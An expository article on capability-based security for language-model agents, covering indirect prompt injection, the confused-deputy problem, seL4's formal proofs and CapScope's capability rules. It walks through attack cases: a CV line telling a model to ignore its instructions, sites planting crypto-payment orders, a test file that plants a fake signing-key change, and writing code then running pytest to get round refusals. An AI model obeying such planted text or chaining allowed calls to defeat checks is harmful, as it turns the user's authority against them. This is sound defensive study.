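# Capability-based security for language model agents and proofs that model output creates no new rights

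## How an agent's text becomes an action, and where its rights come from

Capability-based security for language model agents keeps the right to act in ordinary software outside the model. When engineers connect a language model to tools, other software carries out the requests in the model's text, such as changing files, sending email or making payments. In a capability-based design, that software keeps a record of what the agent may do for the current task and checks each request against it before acting. Nothing the model writes can add to the record. The idea comes from operating system research of the 1960s. Security researchers began applying it to agents around 2025, when it had become clear that a sentence on a web page or in an email could redirect an agent.

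### The agent loop

An agent is a language model together with its harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, receives its output and runs its tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle using a request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its notes about the user (including where the user lives), descriptions of the available tools and the request itself. It sends all of this to the model as one list of messages, called the context. The model returns structured text that names a tool, here the weather service, and gives its arguments. The harness parses that text, runs the tool and appends the forecast to the context. It then calls the model again with the longer context, and this time the output names the spreadsheet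 tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a step limit. The user gets a final message, which may omit most of the intermediate steps.

A tool call is a tool name with concrete arguments, and its effect is whatever it changes or discloses outside the model. The harness carries out every call, not the model, so the harness is the natural place for a check. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, an authorization layer for coding agents, and sorts these agents' effects into reading files, writing files and running commands. Running commands is by far the broadest category, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets or install packages with all the user's privileges.

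The context mixes text from different sources. In a coding session, the request and private settings come from the developer the agent works for, while repository files and command output may come from anyone who ever contributed to the project. Text that an attacker may have influenced is called untrusted content, and once it enters the context, it is in the same list as the user's request. Many harnesses add a standing instruction that warns the model against malicious text. As Pirch and colleagues observe, such guidance works only through the model, so later text in the context can override it.

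### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no access to an agent writes something the agent will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated this against Bing's chat service and code-completion engines. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

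Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens so far. The markers that label one passage as the developer's and another as a document's are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) presents a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by their content alone, some attacker text will pass as a command with non-zero probability. The paper only sketches the proof. The theorem also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, since a non-zero probability can be tiny. It does support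 the narrower claim that training can lower the rate of successful attacks but can't guarantee that none will succeed.

How far the rate has fallen depends on who is attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded if it produced a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no trace of that action in the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

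Newer models resist the same attacks better. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) then used teams of cooperating AI agents to write injections, and these could still reliably trick models rated robust in earlier tests. Resistance dropped as the attacking agents became more capable. The experiment switched off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models, so it measured the models' own resistance.

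Injections have also turned up on ordinary web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections found in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It also describes a page, found by the security company Forcepoint, that contained a fully specified PayPal transaction for agents able to pay. Neither company saw a sophisticated coordinated campaign. Another firm, Zscaler, found a site whose hidden text told agents to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency, and tested an agent on it with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Such sites asked for one to five dollars, perhaps to stay within an agent's spending limit.

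The harness usually can't tell a hijacked tool call from a legitimate one, because it receives a tool name and arguments with no reliable record of which sentence in the context prompted them. Bouras and colleagues imagine a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. A test file from a malicious contributor prints an official-looking note saying that a signing key has changed and that the build will work again once the new key is in src/auth/keys.py. The attacker chose that key and can forge login tokens with it. The resulting tool call writes to an ordinary source file, as a legitimate fix might. So after the model has read untrusted content, the harness has to treat every call the model proposes as a request that may have come from whoever wrote that content.

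### The confused deputy

Computer security has had a name for this situation since 1988, when Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*. The paper recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in its own file, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it "home files license", the right to write files in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because it had the license, and the billing records were lost.

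Hardy examined why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler drawing some authority from the user who ran it and some from its license, with no way to keep them apart.

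The license is a case of ambient authority, which a program exercises merely by naming a resource, because the account it runs under already has the right. The string "(SYSX)BILL" carried no permission, and the user who typed it had no right to that file. It worked because the compiler's standing right applied to whatever name it was given. Most software on Unix and Windows runs this way, with all the rights of the person who started it, and so does an agent that someone simply launches from their own account.

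| Tymshare's compiler | An agent under a user's account |
|---|---|
| The compiler, which opens whatever file a user names | The harness, which runs whatever tool call the model proposes |
| Home files license | The account's rights over files, network and saved passwords |
| The user who typed a file name | The attacker whose text reached the context |
| The name "(SYSX)BILL" | A path, address or command in the tool call |
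| The statistics file, which the license was for | The files that the task requires |
| The billing records | The signing key in src/auth/keys.py |
| The operating system's check, which the compiler passes | The operating system's check, which the user's account passes |

An agent is easier to attack than the Tymshare compiler was, and harder to fix. The user who misused the compiler had an account and ran it himself, but an agent's attacker needs only to publish a page or contribute a file, and each new document in the context may add another party whose instructions the agent follows. The compiler was also fixed code, which its programmers could rewrite to specify which authority to use. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no comparable rewrite makes a model keep different parties' instructions separate, and he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit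 what the system can do.

### Capabilities and the component that checks them

Hardy's own remedy was to do away with the bare file name. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. A capability both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it, so a user with no right to the billing records would have nothing to hand over. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, likened it to an unforgeable ticket. More exactly, a capability is an unforgeable right to perform named operations on a named resource, such as reading the files under one directory. (In AI research the word often means a model's skill, which is a different matter.)

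Some operating systems hold capabilities in the kernel, the core program that controls the machine. A language model can only emit strings, so designs for agents have to adapt this idea. CapScope stores the capabilities in the harness, still lets the model name files by their paths, and checks whether a stored capability covers each call. An agent's grant is the recorded set of capabilities issued to it for one task.

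The authority of a program or agent is all the effects it can bring about with the rights it holds, which may go well beyond what the list of rights suggests. For example, an agent might have permission to run pytest, a common testing program. Pytest runs the project's own code, so anyone who can change that code can use the agent's permission to do things other than testing.

A reference monitor checks capabilities. Anderson (1972) proposed it to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to attack it. Operating systems of the day had more than 100,000 instructions that ran with unlimited privilege, too many for anyone to verify. The reference monitor would be a separate mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, programs or devices against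 what the user is allowed to do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test.

Complete mediation is the requirement that every attempt go through the check. For an agent, this means that no effect can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the main underpinning of a protection system. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of programs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.

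In an agent, the reference monitor is a broker, a component that holds the passwords and keys, checks each tool call against the grant and performs the effect. The broker belongs to the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For CapScope, that includes the stored grants and the code that decides whether a path or command falls within them, but not the model. Pirch and colleagues draw the same boundary by comparing an agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel and the tools are system calls. Such a guarantee still holds if the model is hijacked, but a mistake in the code that compares two file paths can break it.

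### The threat model

The security claims here concern an attacker who can steer everything the model writes, including the choice of tool, each argument, instructions to other agents and any explanation to the user. The attacker cannot alter the broker, the stored grants or the user's own input. Bouras and colleagues make similar assumptions for CapScope.

Assuming that the attacker fully controls the model is pessimistic, since injection attacks succeed a few percent of the time or less, but it simplifies the analysis. A guarantee that holds even when the attacker dictates every word doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection or how capable future attackers are. The assumption that the user's input is trusted is easier to break. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the input includes untrusted content, and a guarantee that relies on this assumption no longer applies.

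The goal is also limited to authorization security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen. Bhattarai and Vu separate this from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a harmful email, and an agent with a five-dollar spending limit can lose five dollars.

### How text might create a right

Under ambient authority, an agent can act on anything the user's account can access just by naming it in its output. If the agent overwrites the signing key, it gains no new right, because the user's account could always write that file. It uses an existing right in a way nobody intended. If the harness uses only the rights granted to the agent, naming a file is not enough to access it.

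An agent's text can also become policy, because an agent that can write files may be able to write the ones that determine what it is allowed to do. Bouras and colleagues cite CurXecute, a 2025 vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, in which an injection led to the creation of a configuration file for connecting external tools, which in turn led to the attacker's code running on the machine. Preventing the agent from changing its policy blocks this kind of attack. A model can still help write the policy. CapScope has a model propose the limits for a task from the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code then validates the proposal and freezes it before the agent opens any file. The attacker's text therefore arrives too late to change the limits, except perhaps in the file names, which a contributor can choose and which the CapScope tests left out.

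Text can also persuade a person. When a task turns out to need something outside the grant, a harness may ask the user to approve one more capability. Bouras and colleagues treat the approval as minting, the creation of a capability that does not derive from one the agent already holds, and the model cannot approve its own request. The right formally comes from the user, but if the user relies on the model's explanation, an attacker may have dictated that explanation. The competition gives some reason to worry, since most of its winning attacks ended with a reply that hid the harm, though those replies were final reports and not requests for approval. The CapScope experiments ran with approval switched off, so they provide no evidence about this risk.

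Suppose a harness gives its agent no ambient authority, keeps the policy where the agent cannot write to it, and lets only the user grant new rights. Could an attacker who controls every word the model outputs still cause an effect that the existing grants do not permit? What must be true of the software and people around the model to prevent this?

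## Capability operating systems and what has been proved about them

Operating system researchers have studied this question since the 1960s, with an ordinary program in place of the model. A hostile program can pass the kernel any number or name, so the kernel must ensure that none of them gives the program a right it did not already have. Researchers have proved that this holds for one kernel, seL4, down to its C code, with a computer checking every step of the proof. How much of that assurance carries over to an agent depends on what the theorems assume and on how a language model differs from an ordinary program.

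### How a kernel makes a right unforgeable

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the word "capability" first appeared in 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical supervisor (the core of an operating system) for a computer shared by many programs. For each computation, the supervisor keeps a list of capabilities, called a C-list. Each entry contains a pointer to an object, such as a segment of memory, and the operations allowed on it, such as reading or executing. A running program refers to a memory word by a pair [i, a], where i is a position in its own C-list and a is a location inside the segment, and never handles the entry itself. If entry 5 permits reading a segment, then reading [5, 100] fetches word 100 of that segment. If the program tries to use entry 6 but has no such entry, the supervisor suspends the program and alerts the computation that created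 it.

A program can write any index, but an index only selects among rights that the supervisor has already recorded for that program. The number 5 can refer to something else, or to nothing, in another program's C-list. Dennis and Van Horn included an instruction that copies the contents of a capability into ordinary memory to help with debugging. The copy is harmless because the supervisor consults only the C-list. Unlike a password, this protection does not depend on secrecy, so a program that reads another program's whole C-list gains no rights.

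seL4 works the same way. It is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides only basic services such as threads, memory and messages. It stores capabilities in its own protected objects, and a thread refers to one by an address within the set of capabilities assigned to it. As Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), observe, a program can fabricate an address but never a capability. The kernel simply rejects addresses that lead nowhere.

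However, the table protects nothing if a program can gain new entries too easily. The object-capability model, which describes such systems in general, allows four ways to obtain a reference, its form of capability.

| Way | How the reference arises | Example in seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | A holds it when the system starts | The first thread starts with complete authority |
| Parenthood | A creates B and receives the only reference to B | A thread turns unallocated memory into a new object and receives a capability for it |
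| Endowment | A creates B and gives it some of A's own references | The first thread sets up a component and gives it a subset of its capabilities |
| Introduction | A holds references to B and C, and sends B the one to C | A thread sends a capability in a message, which requires a special right called Grant |

Rights can therefore spread only along existing connections. Knowing or correctly guessing an object's name is not one of the four ways to gain a right to it.

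When a Unix process opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a small integer that indexes a table the kernel keeps for that process. Descriptors work much like capabilities, but a process can pass the kernel a path and get a descriptor for nearly anything its user may access. This is the ambient authority that caused the Tymshare compiler's failure.

Capsicum, which Watson and colleagues presented in 2010 and which later became part of the FreeBSD operating system, closes this route for programs that opt in. A program opens the files it needs and then enters "capability mode", which it can't leave. The kernel then stops looking up system-wide names for it. The program can use the descriptors it holds, any that other processes send it, and files beneath a directory whose descriptor it holds. Capsicum also attaches finer rights to descriptors, so a program might be able to read a file but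 not change its permissions. The drawback of such a retrofit is that programs written to open files by path at any time will fail in capability mode until someone rewrites them.

### Can a program ever obtain a given right?

Even when rights move only in fixed ways, it can be hard to predict where they will end up. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formulated this as the safety question of whether a subject, such as a process, can ever acquire a particular right to an object from a given starting configuration.

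Their model records rights in a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Langweg's *Information Security and Security Architecture* lists the six primitive operations that change the matrix: entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A designer combines these operations into commands with conditions, such as "if A owns file F, give B the right to read F".

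Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. The commands can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with rights in the matrix representing symbols on the machine's tape. A designer can arrange the commands so that a certain right appears exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will halt. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question stays undecidable even if commands can only add to the matrix. It becomes decidable if each command performs a single primitive operation. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the original proof of how hard that restricted problem is.

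The undecidability comes from allowing arbitrary rules, and a designer can choose simpler ones. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this result with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. For that system, an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the system's size. Models of this type, called take-grant models, represent rights as links in a graph. A subject with a "take" right over something may take any right that thing holds. A subject with a "grant" right over something may give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create objects and give up rights.

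A link in such a model can carry rights in both directions, even if its designer intended only one. Suppose A may grant rights to B, and B can read a payroll file that A can't. A creates an empty object, keeps the right to take from it, and grants B the right to put rights into it. If B puts in its right to the payroll file, A can take that right out. The analysis has to assume that B will cooperate, since an attacker may control B. It therefore groups everything connected by such links, ignoring their direction, and assumes that each member can obtain all the group's rights. This gives an upper bound on the rights each member can obtain. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), note that the bound holds however long the system runs.

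If an operator can add arbitrary conditional rules, such as one that lets an agent approve another's request after a third has reviewed it, there may be no general method for determining which rights an agent could end up with. This is a reason to give agent systems a small, fixed set of rules for changing rights.

### The seL4 theorems

Members of the seL4 team twice tried to prove that the kernel follows the take-grant rules step by step. Both attempts ran into trouble because one seL4 call performs several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between those steps. Sewell and colleagues instead compared the kernel with a fixed upper bound, called a policy.

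An engineer writes a policy by sorting everything in the system, including threads, memory and message channels, into a few components and listing the rights each may hold over the others. The policy P is a set of triples (a, r, b), each meaning that component a may hold right r over component b. For a kernel state s, let auth(s) be the set of triples describing the rights actually in force. The state respects the policy if auth(s) ⊆ P.

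The rights in force include more than the stored capabilities. For example, a thread may have to wait for a receiver before it can finish sending a message. To save time, the kernel doesn't check the thread's capability again when the message goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about reusing old checks like this. Sewell and colleagues therefore count the waiting state as a right in itself, which the policy has to allow.

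The first theorem, authority confinement, is that no kernel call takes the rights in force beyond the policy. Writing s → s′ for a call that changes the state from s to s′:

auth(s) ⊆ P and s → s′ imply auth(s′) ⊆ P

The other theorem, integrity, is that a component can change only what the policy lets it change. If c is the component that is running:

auth(s) ⊆ P and s → s′ imply that P permits c to make every change between s and s′

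The component may change anything within itself. It may also, for instance, deliver a message to a thread waiting on a channel the component can send to. The theorems cover every kernel call, with any arguments. They also cover sequences of calls, because confinement ensures that the system still respects the policy after each call, and a series of permitted changes is itself permitted.

Both theorems require the policy to be "well-formed" for the component that is running. The policy must give that component full rights over itself but not complete control of another component, because the running component could then act through the other one. If the running component can send capabilities to another component, the policy must treat the two as one. The policy must also let the running component send any message that a hardware interrupt might trigger, because interrupts can arrive while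 it runs. The theorems also rely on general facts about the kernel's state, which the team had proved earlier.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a device that connects a user's terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications and must not let information pass between them. A full copy of Linux routes the traffic. Its millions of lines of code are too many to verify, but it only ever has access to one network, so the theorems limit the damage it can do. When the user switches networks, a small router manager removes that copy of Linux and starts a fresh one. The manager needs access to both networks and control over the router, so the theorems don't apply to it and someone has to verify its code separately.

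An agent and its broker could have a similar relationship. If the agent's process could only send messages to the broker, the seL4 theorems would rule out other ways for it to change anything outside itself. They would not show that the broker checks those messages correctly.

The proof took about ten person-months and required no changes to the kernel. An earlier proof had already exposed a few access control violations in the kernel's specification. They involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities for threads, and the developers removed them.

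### From a model to the C code

Sewell and colleagues did not prove their theorems directly about C code. They used an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel call should do, and carried the results over to the code by refinement. An implementation C refines a specification A if C can do only what A allows. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e:

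behaviours(C, s, e) ⊆ behaviours(A, s, e)

If none of A's behaviours exceeds the policy, none of C's can, because each of C's behaviours is also one of A's.

Klein and colleagues reported the refinement proof for seL4 in 2009, after about 25 person-years of work. That proof greatly reduced the work needed for the later security proofs. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that proving integrity directly about the C code would have taken roughly another 25 person-years. Earlier proofs about capability kernels, such as one for EROS, covered simpler models that had no formal connection to the code. Similarly, a proof about a simplified description of an agent harness doesn't rule out a bug in the harness itself.

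### The information-flow proof

Integrity limits only what a component can change. Murray and colleagues added a proof about what it can learn. The proof uses a form of noninterference, the property that changing inputs of one class never changes outputs of another. They divide the system into partitions and specify which may send information to which.

Take two runs of the system that start in states s and t and last for n steps. The states must agree on partition p, on every partition that may influence p during those steps, and on the scheduler, which decides what runs when. They may differ in any other way, such as in the secrets of a partition that may not influence p. If Q is the set of parts on which the two states must agree, and sₙ and tₙ are the states after n steps, the theorem is:

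s and t agree on Q implies sₙ and tₙ agree on p

The contents of p therefore can't depend on those secrets.

Refinement does not preserve every property of this kind. Suppose a specification lets the kernel return any free identification number. Code that returns an even number when a secret bit is 0 and an odd number when it is 1 satisfies the specification but leaks the bit. Murray and colleagues chose a definition of security that rules out specifications that leave such visible choices open. Making the specification definite enough took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

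They also had to restrict how the partitions use the kernel:

- The system must switch off all interrupts except the timer's, because the kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.
- Partitions can't destroy the channels between them. seL4 deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so deleting a capability could reveal whether another partition still held one. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can reach it.
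- Devices can't use direct memory access, which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor.
- Partitions can't pass capabilities to each other.

The deletion problem surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. An agent's tools probably offer many more such channels. For example, an error message that a file name is already taken reveals that the file exists, even to an agent with no right to read it.

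The proof doesn't cover timing. A partition could signal to another by affecting how quickly a shared cache responds, or by making a system call just before its turn ends, which delays the next partition. The proof also assumes that the hardware, compiler, boot code and about 450 lines of assembly work correctly. It applies only after the first thread, which starts with complete authority, has set up the partitions correctly and shut itself down.

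### When the confined program is a language model

Trusted software has to interpret the output of both threads and language models. A thread runs code written to use addresses in its own set of capabilities, but a model holds no references, so the host (the harness or broker) has to decide what each string the model emits refers to.

The host can give the model opaque handles. It might add "h4: quarterly report, read only" to the context and store the corresponding capability as entry h4 in a table for that agent. When the model uses h4 in a tool call, the host looks it up as a kernel would look up an index. The host must look only in the table of the agent that made the call, because text in the context may end up in logs or in messages to other people. If it accepted h4 from any caller, as it would a password, everyone who saw the handle would gain the right to read the report.

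Alternatively, the model can use ordinary names, such as file paths, and the host can check whether a stored capability covers them, as CapScope does. This suits coding agents, which already work with paths and often create files that nobody could have listed in advance. But a file can have several names because of links, relative paths or differences in capitalization, so the check and the tool must resolve each name to the same file. With a handle, the host can resolve the name once, when it creates the table entry.

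Neither method prevents the model from becoming a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy works because fixed code decides which capability to use for which purpose. A model with two file handles in its context might follow an instruction on a web page to copy the contents of one file into the other. The seL4 theorems don't address this either, since they prove limits on what a component can do with all its rights together, not on which right it uses for which purpose. An agent needs a particularly narrow set of rights because any of them may end up serving an attacker.

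### Agent designs modelled on kernels

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) each propose an operating system layer for agents. The capOS *Proposal* describes how capOS, a capability operating system still in development, would run language models.

| System | What the untrusted program presents | Where the right is | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
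| seL4 | An address | Kernel objects | A working kernel with machine-checked proofs |
| Capsicum | A file descriptor | A kernel table for each process | A part of FreeBSD |
| AgenticOS | A named operation and a capability identifier | A policy layer outside the agent | A conceptual architecture |
| AgentKernel | A request through one of three adapters | A security kernel outside the agent | An architecture, with tests and machine-checked proofs still to come |
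| capOS agent runtime | A tool name and arguments | A process separate from the model | A specification and some of the underlying system |

In AgenticOS, an agent submits a manifest before it starts, listing the documents, network addresses and tools it needs. A builder generates an interface with only those operations, so an agent that listed no network addresses has no network function to call. Each call carries a capability identifier. A policy layer checks the call against the manifest, and a gateway that holds the passwords carries it out.

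AgenticOS permanently excludes general system calls, such as those that open any file or start any program. However, its standard operations include applying patches and running unit tests, which together let an agent run its own code, as with pytest. The exclusion is therefore only as strong as the limits on the test runner. Zhao and colleagues recognize that permitted operations may be harmful in combination, and leave theorems about safe combinations to future work.

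AgentKernel places a security kernel between the agent and its model, tools and stored memory. This kernel keeps the agent's private key and gives the agent only an opaque handle for requesting signatures, so a hijacked agent can't copy the key. The agent's effective rights are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context

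Adding another policy can therefore only narrow the agent's rights. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel also installs a list of permitted files and network addresses in the Linux kernel, and the list applies to any program the tool launches.

These rules resemble authority confinement, but the trusted computing base is much larger than seL4's. It includes a remote registry of agents, as well as language models that screen incoming text and judge ambiguous actions. An attacker might be able to fool these models. Zou and colleagues also assume that the agent has no leftover passwords or direct connections that bypass the adapters, and they make whoever deploys the system responsible for ensuring this.

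The capOS design separates the model from the user's rights most clearly. The model runs in a process that has no access to the user's files, terminal or secrets. Another process, the runner, holds the capabilities for the user's session. No method for calling the model accepts a capability as an argument. When the model proposes a tool call, the runner looks up the tool's name in its list and checks the form of the arguments. Depending on the tool, it then makes the call, asks the user, requires the user to log in again, or refuses. If the model's ordinary text contains a command to delete every file, nothing happens, because no software treats that text as a command.

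Much of this design does not exist yet. The proposal marks two of its six essential prerequisites as done, including a launcher that gives each new process an exact set of capabilities. The first version of the agent would use scripted tool calls to test the runner without a real model. The design builds the tool list from the capabilities of the user's whole session and normally lets the model read files without approval. Text could not create a right in such a system, but an attacker who controlled the model could still use any session right that the runner exercises automatically, including many that the task doesn't need.

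## The rules by which rights arise, and the proof that model output adds none

CapScope handles an agent's rights with three rules. Mint creates capabilities, Derive narrows them for a sub-agent, and Invoke uses them to run a tool. Bouras and colleagues state the rules formally, so a reader can work out what an attacker who controls all of the model's output could do with each one.

### A capability as an effect type and a test

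CapScope writes a capability as a pair, Cap[e, φ]. Here e is an effect type, which is Read, Write or Exec (running a command), and φ is a predicate, a test that accepts or rejects the arguments of a tool call. A capability covers a call if the tool has effect type e and the arguments pass φ. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests, and the harness grants it three capabilities:

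- c₁ = Cap[Read, the path is under project/]
- c₂ = Cap[Write, the path is under src/, the project's source directory]
- c₃ = Cap[Exec, the command runs pytest]

The path tests first resolve any ".." steps and symbolic links (entries that point to another file) to find the file a path leads to. The command test splits a compound command into parts and checks each part, so c₃ covers "pytest tests/" but not "pytest; curl" followed by an attacker's address. It also allows some commands for reading and navigation, such as ls and grep.

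The rules compare capabilities using the relation c′ ⪯ c, which holds if both have the same effect type and c accepts every argument that c′ accepts. For example, permission to write only src/parser.py is ⪯ c₂. CapScope stores each scope as structured data, such as a path prefix, and checks whether one prefix lies inside the other, because no program could try every possible path.

### The three rules

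For each agent, the harness keeps a store Σ of capabilities and a context ctx, the text that the model reads. It also keeps D, the ceiling on rights for the whole task. The main agent's store can be smaller than D, since an agent that only coordinates may pass on rights it never uses.

Mint adds capabilities to the ceiling. If P is a policy that the harness trusts, I is trusted input, and P applied to I gives the set of capabilities C, then:

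⟨D; ctx⟩ → ⟨D ∪ C; ctx⟩

D is empty when a session starts, so the first Mint makes it equal to C. The harness then selects the main agent's store from D.

Derive applies when an agent delegates part of the task. The model requests a set of capabilities C′ for the sub-agent, and the harness may add some that the sub-agent's role normally needs. The sub-agent receives only those that fall within the ceiling:

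Σ_sub = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}

If the sub-agent delegates in turn, its own store takes the place of D.

Invoke runs a tool. The model proposes tool t with arguments a, and eff(t) is the tool's effect type. If Σ contains some Cap[e, φ] with eff(t) = e and φ(a) true, the harness runs the tool and adds its result o to the context:

⟨Σ; ctx⟩ → ⟨Σ; ctx · o⟩

Otherwise the model gets a refusal.

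During the task, the rules use the model's text in two places, as the requested set C′ and as the proposed call (t, a). The harness compares each with capabilities that already exist. Whatever the agent reads, including an attacker's instructions, goes into ctx, and no rule computes a capability from ctx.

### Proof by induction

Bouras and colleagues inspect the rules and conclude that every effect traces back to a trusted Mint. The full argument is by induction on the number of steps. Let M be the set of all capabilities minted so far. The claim is that every capability c in the ceiling or in any agent's store has an ancestor in M, meaning some m ∈ M with c ⪯ m.

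Before the first step, the ceiling and the stores are empty, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds before some later step.

- If the step is Mint, the new capabilities join both D and M, and each is its own ancestor because c ⪯ c. The others keep the ancestors they had. Selecting the main agent's store from D introduces nothing further.
- If the step is Derive, the harness installs c′ only if c′ ⪯ c for some c in D or in the delegating agent's store. By assumption, c ⪯ m for some m ∈ M. Any argument that c′ accepts, c accepts, and so m accepts it too. Hence c′ ⪯ m.
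- If the step is Invoke, only the context changes.

The claim therefore holds after every step. A call (t, a) runs only after Invoke finds a capability c that covers it. Its ancestor m has the same effect type and accepts every argument that c accepts, so m also covers the call. Every call that runs is therefore covered by a capability that came from a trusted Mint.

The proof does not use the contents of the context, so it holds for any text from any attacker. It does assume that the three rules are the only ones. If the harness reloaded its grants from a file under src/, for example, writing to that file would be a fourth rule, and the induction would fail at that step.

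### The signing key, with one agent

Suppose a single agent holds c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the attack where a malicious test prints a note about a changed signing key. After reading the note, the model proposes whatever the attacker wants.

| Proposed call | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read tests/test_auth.py | c₁ accepts a path under project/ | Runs |
| Run "pytest tests/test_auth.py" | c₃ accepts pytest | Runs, and the attacker's note enters the context |
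| Write ~/.ssh/authorized_keys | The path is outside src/ | Refusal |
| Write src/../../.ssh/authorized_keys | The path leads outside src/ | Refusal |
| Run "pytest; curl" and an address | No capability covers the curl part | Refusal |
| Write src/auth/keys.py | c₂ accepts a path under src/ | Runs |

The file authorized_keys lists the keys that can log in to the developer's account, so the refusals prevent a serious attack. But the last call replaces the project's signing key with the attacker's. No rule failed, and the agent gained no right. The agent has to write under src/ to fix the bug, and c₂ checks where a write goes, not its purpose. Permission to write only the file with the bug would have prevented the key replacement, but someone would have needed to know which file that was before the agent looked.

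The attacker can also get around the refusals by having the agent write a file under src/ containing code that adds a key to authorized_keys, and then run pytest, which executes that code with all the developer's rights. Capabilities cover both calls, but together the calls perform the write that the harness had refused. The induction is about calls, and a call can do more than its name and arguments suggest. Bouras and colleagues leave this problem to a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a running program can reach.

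### From calls to effects

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state a theorem that covers effects as well as calls. They distinguish Req(a), the set of effects that the broker understands action a to request, from Eff(S, a), the set of effects that a actually produces in state S. The state includes the installed tools and their settings, because the same call may do different things after a tool changes. P is the agent's active authority at that moment, and B is the ceiling the user issued. For every action the broker admits:

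Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

So no effect falls outside the ceiling, however many steps the agent takes. Zhang and Zhang call this non-amplification. (*ChainCaps*, a paper on tool-using agents, *ChainCaps* (2026), gives the same name to a different theorem, about limits attached to pieces of data.)

The first inclusion, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), requires the broker's description of a call to include every effect. The pytest attack violates this because the broker receives a request to run tests, but the call also changes authorized_keys. Zhang and Zhang give another case where the harness reloads its settings without updating the broker, and the test runner starts sending its output to a remote server. The broker applies its rule correctly but uses outdated information about the system. Every test run sends out more data, so the number of effects outside the grant is unbounded, even though all the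 theorem's other premises hold. A sandbox that blocks access to the network and outside files for anything pytest starts would fix both cases. The broker could also describe pytest fully, as a request to do anything the account can do, but then no narrow grant would cover it.

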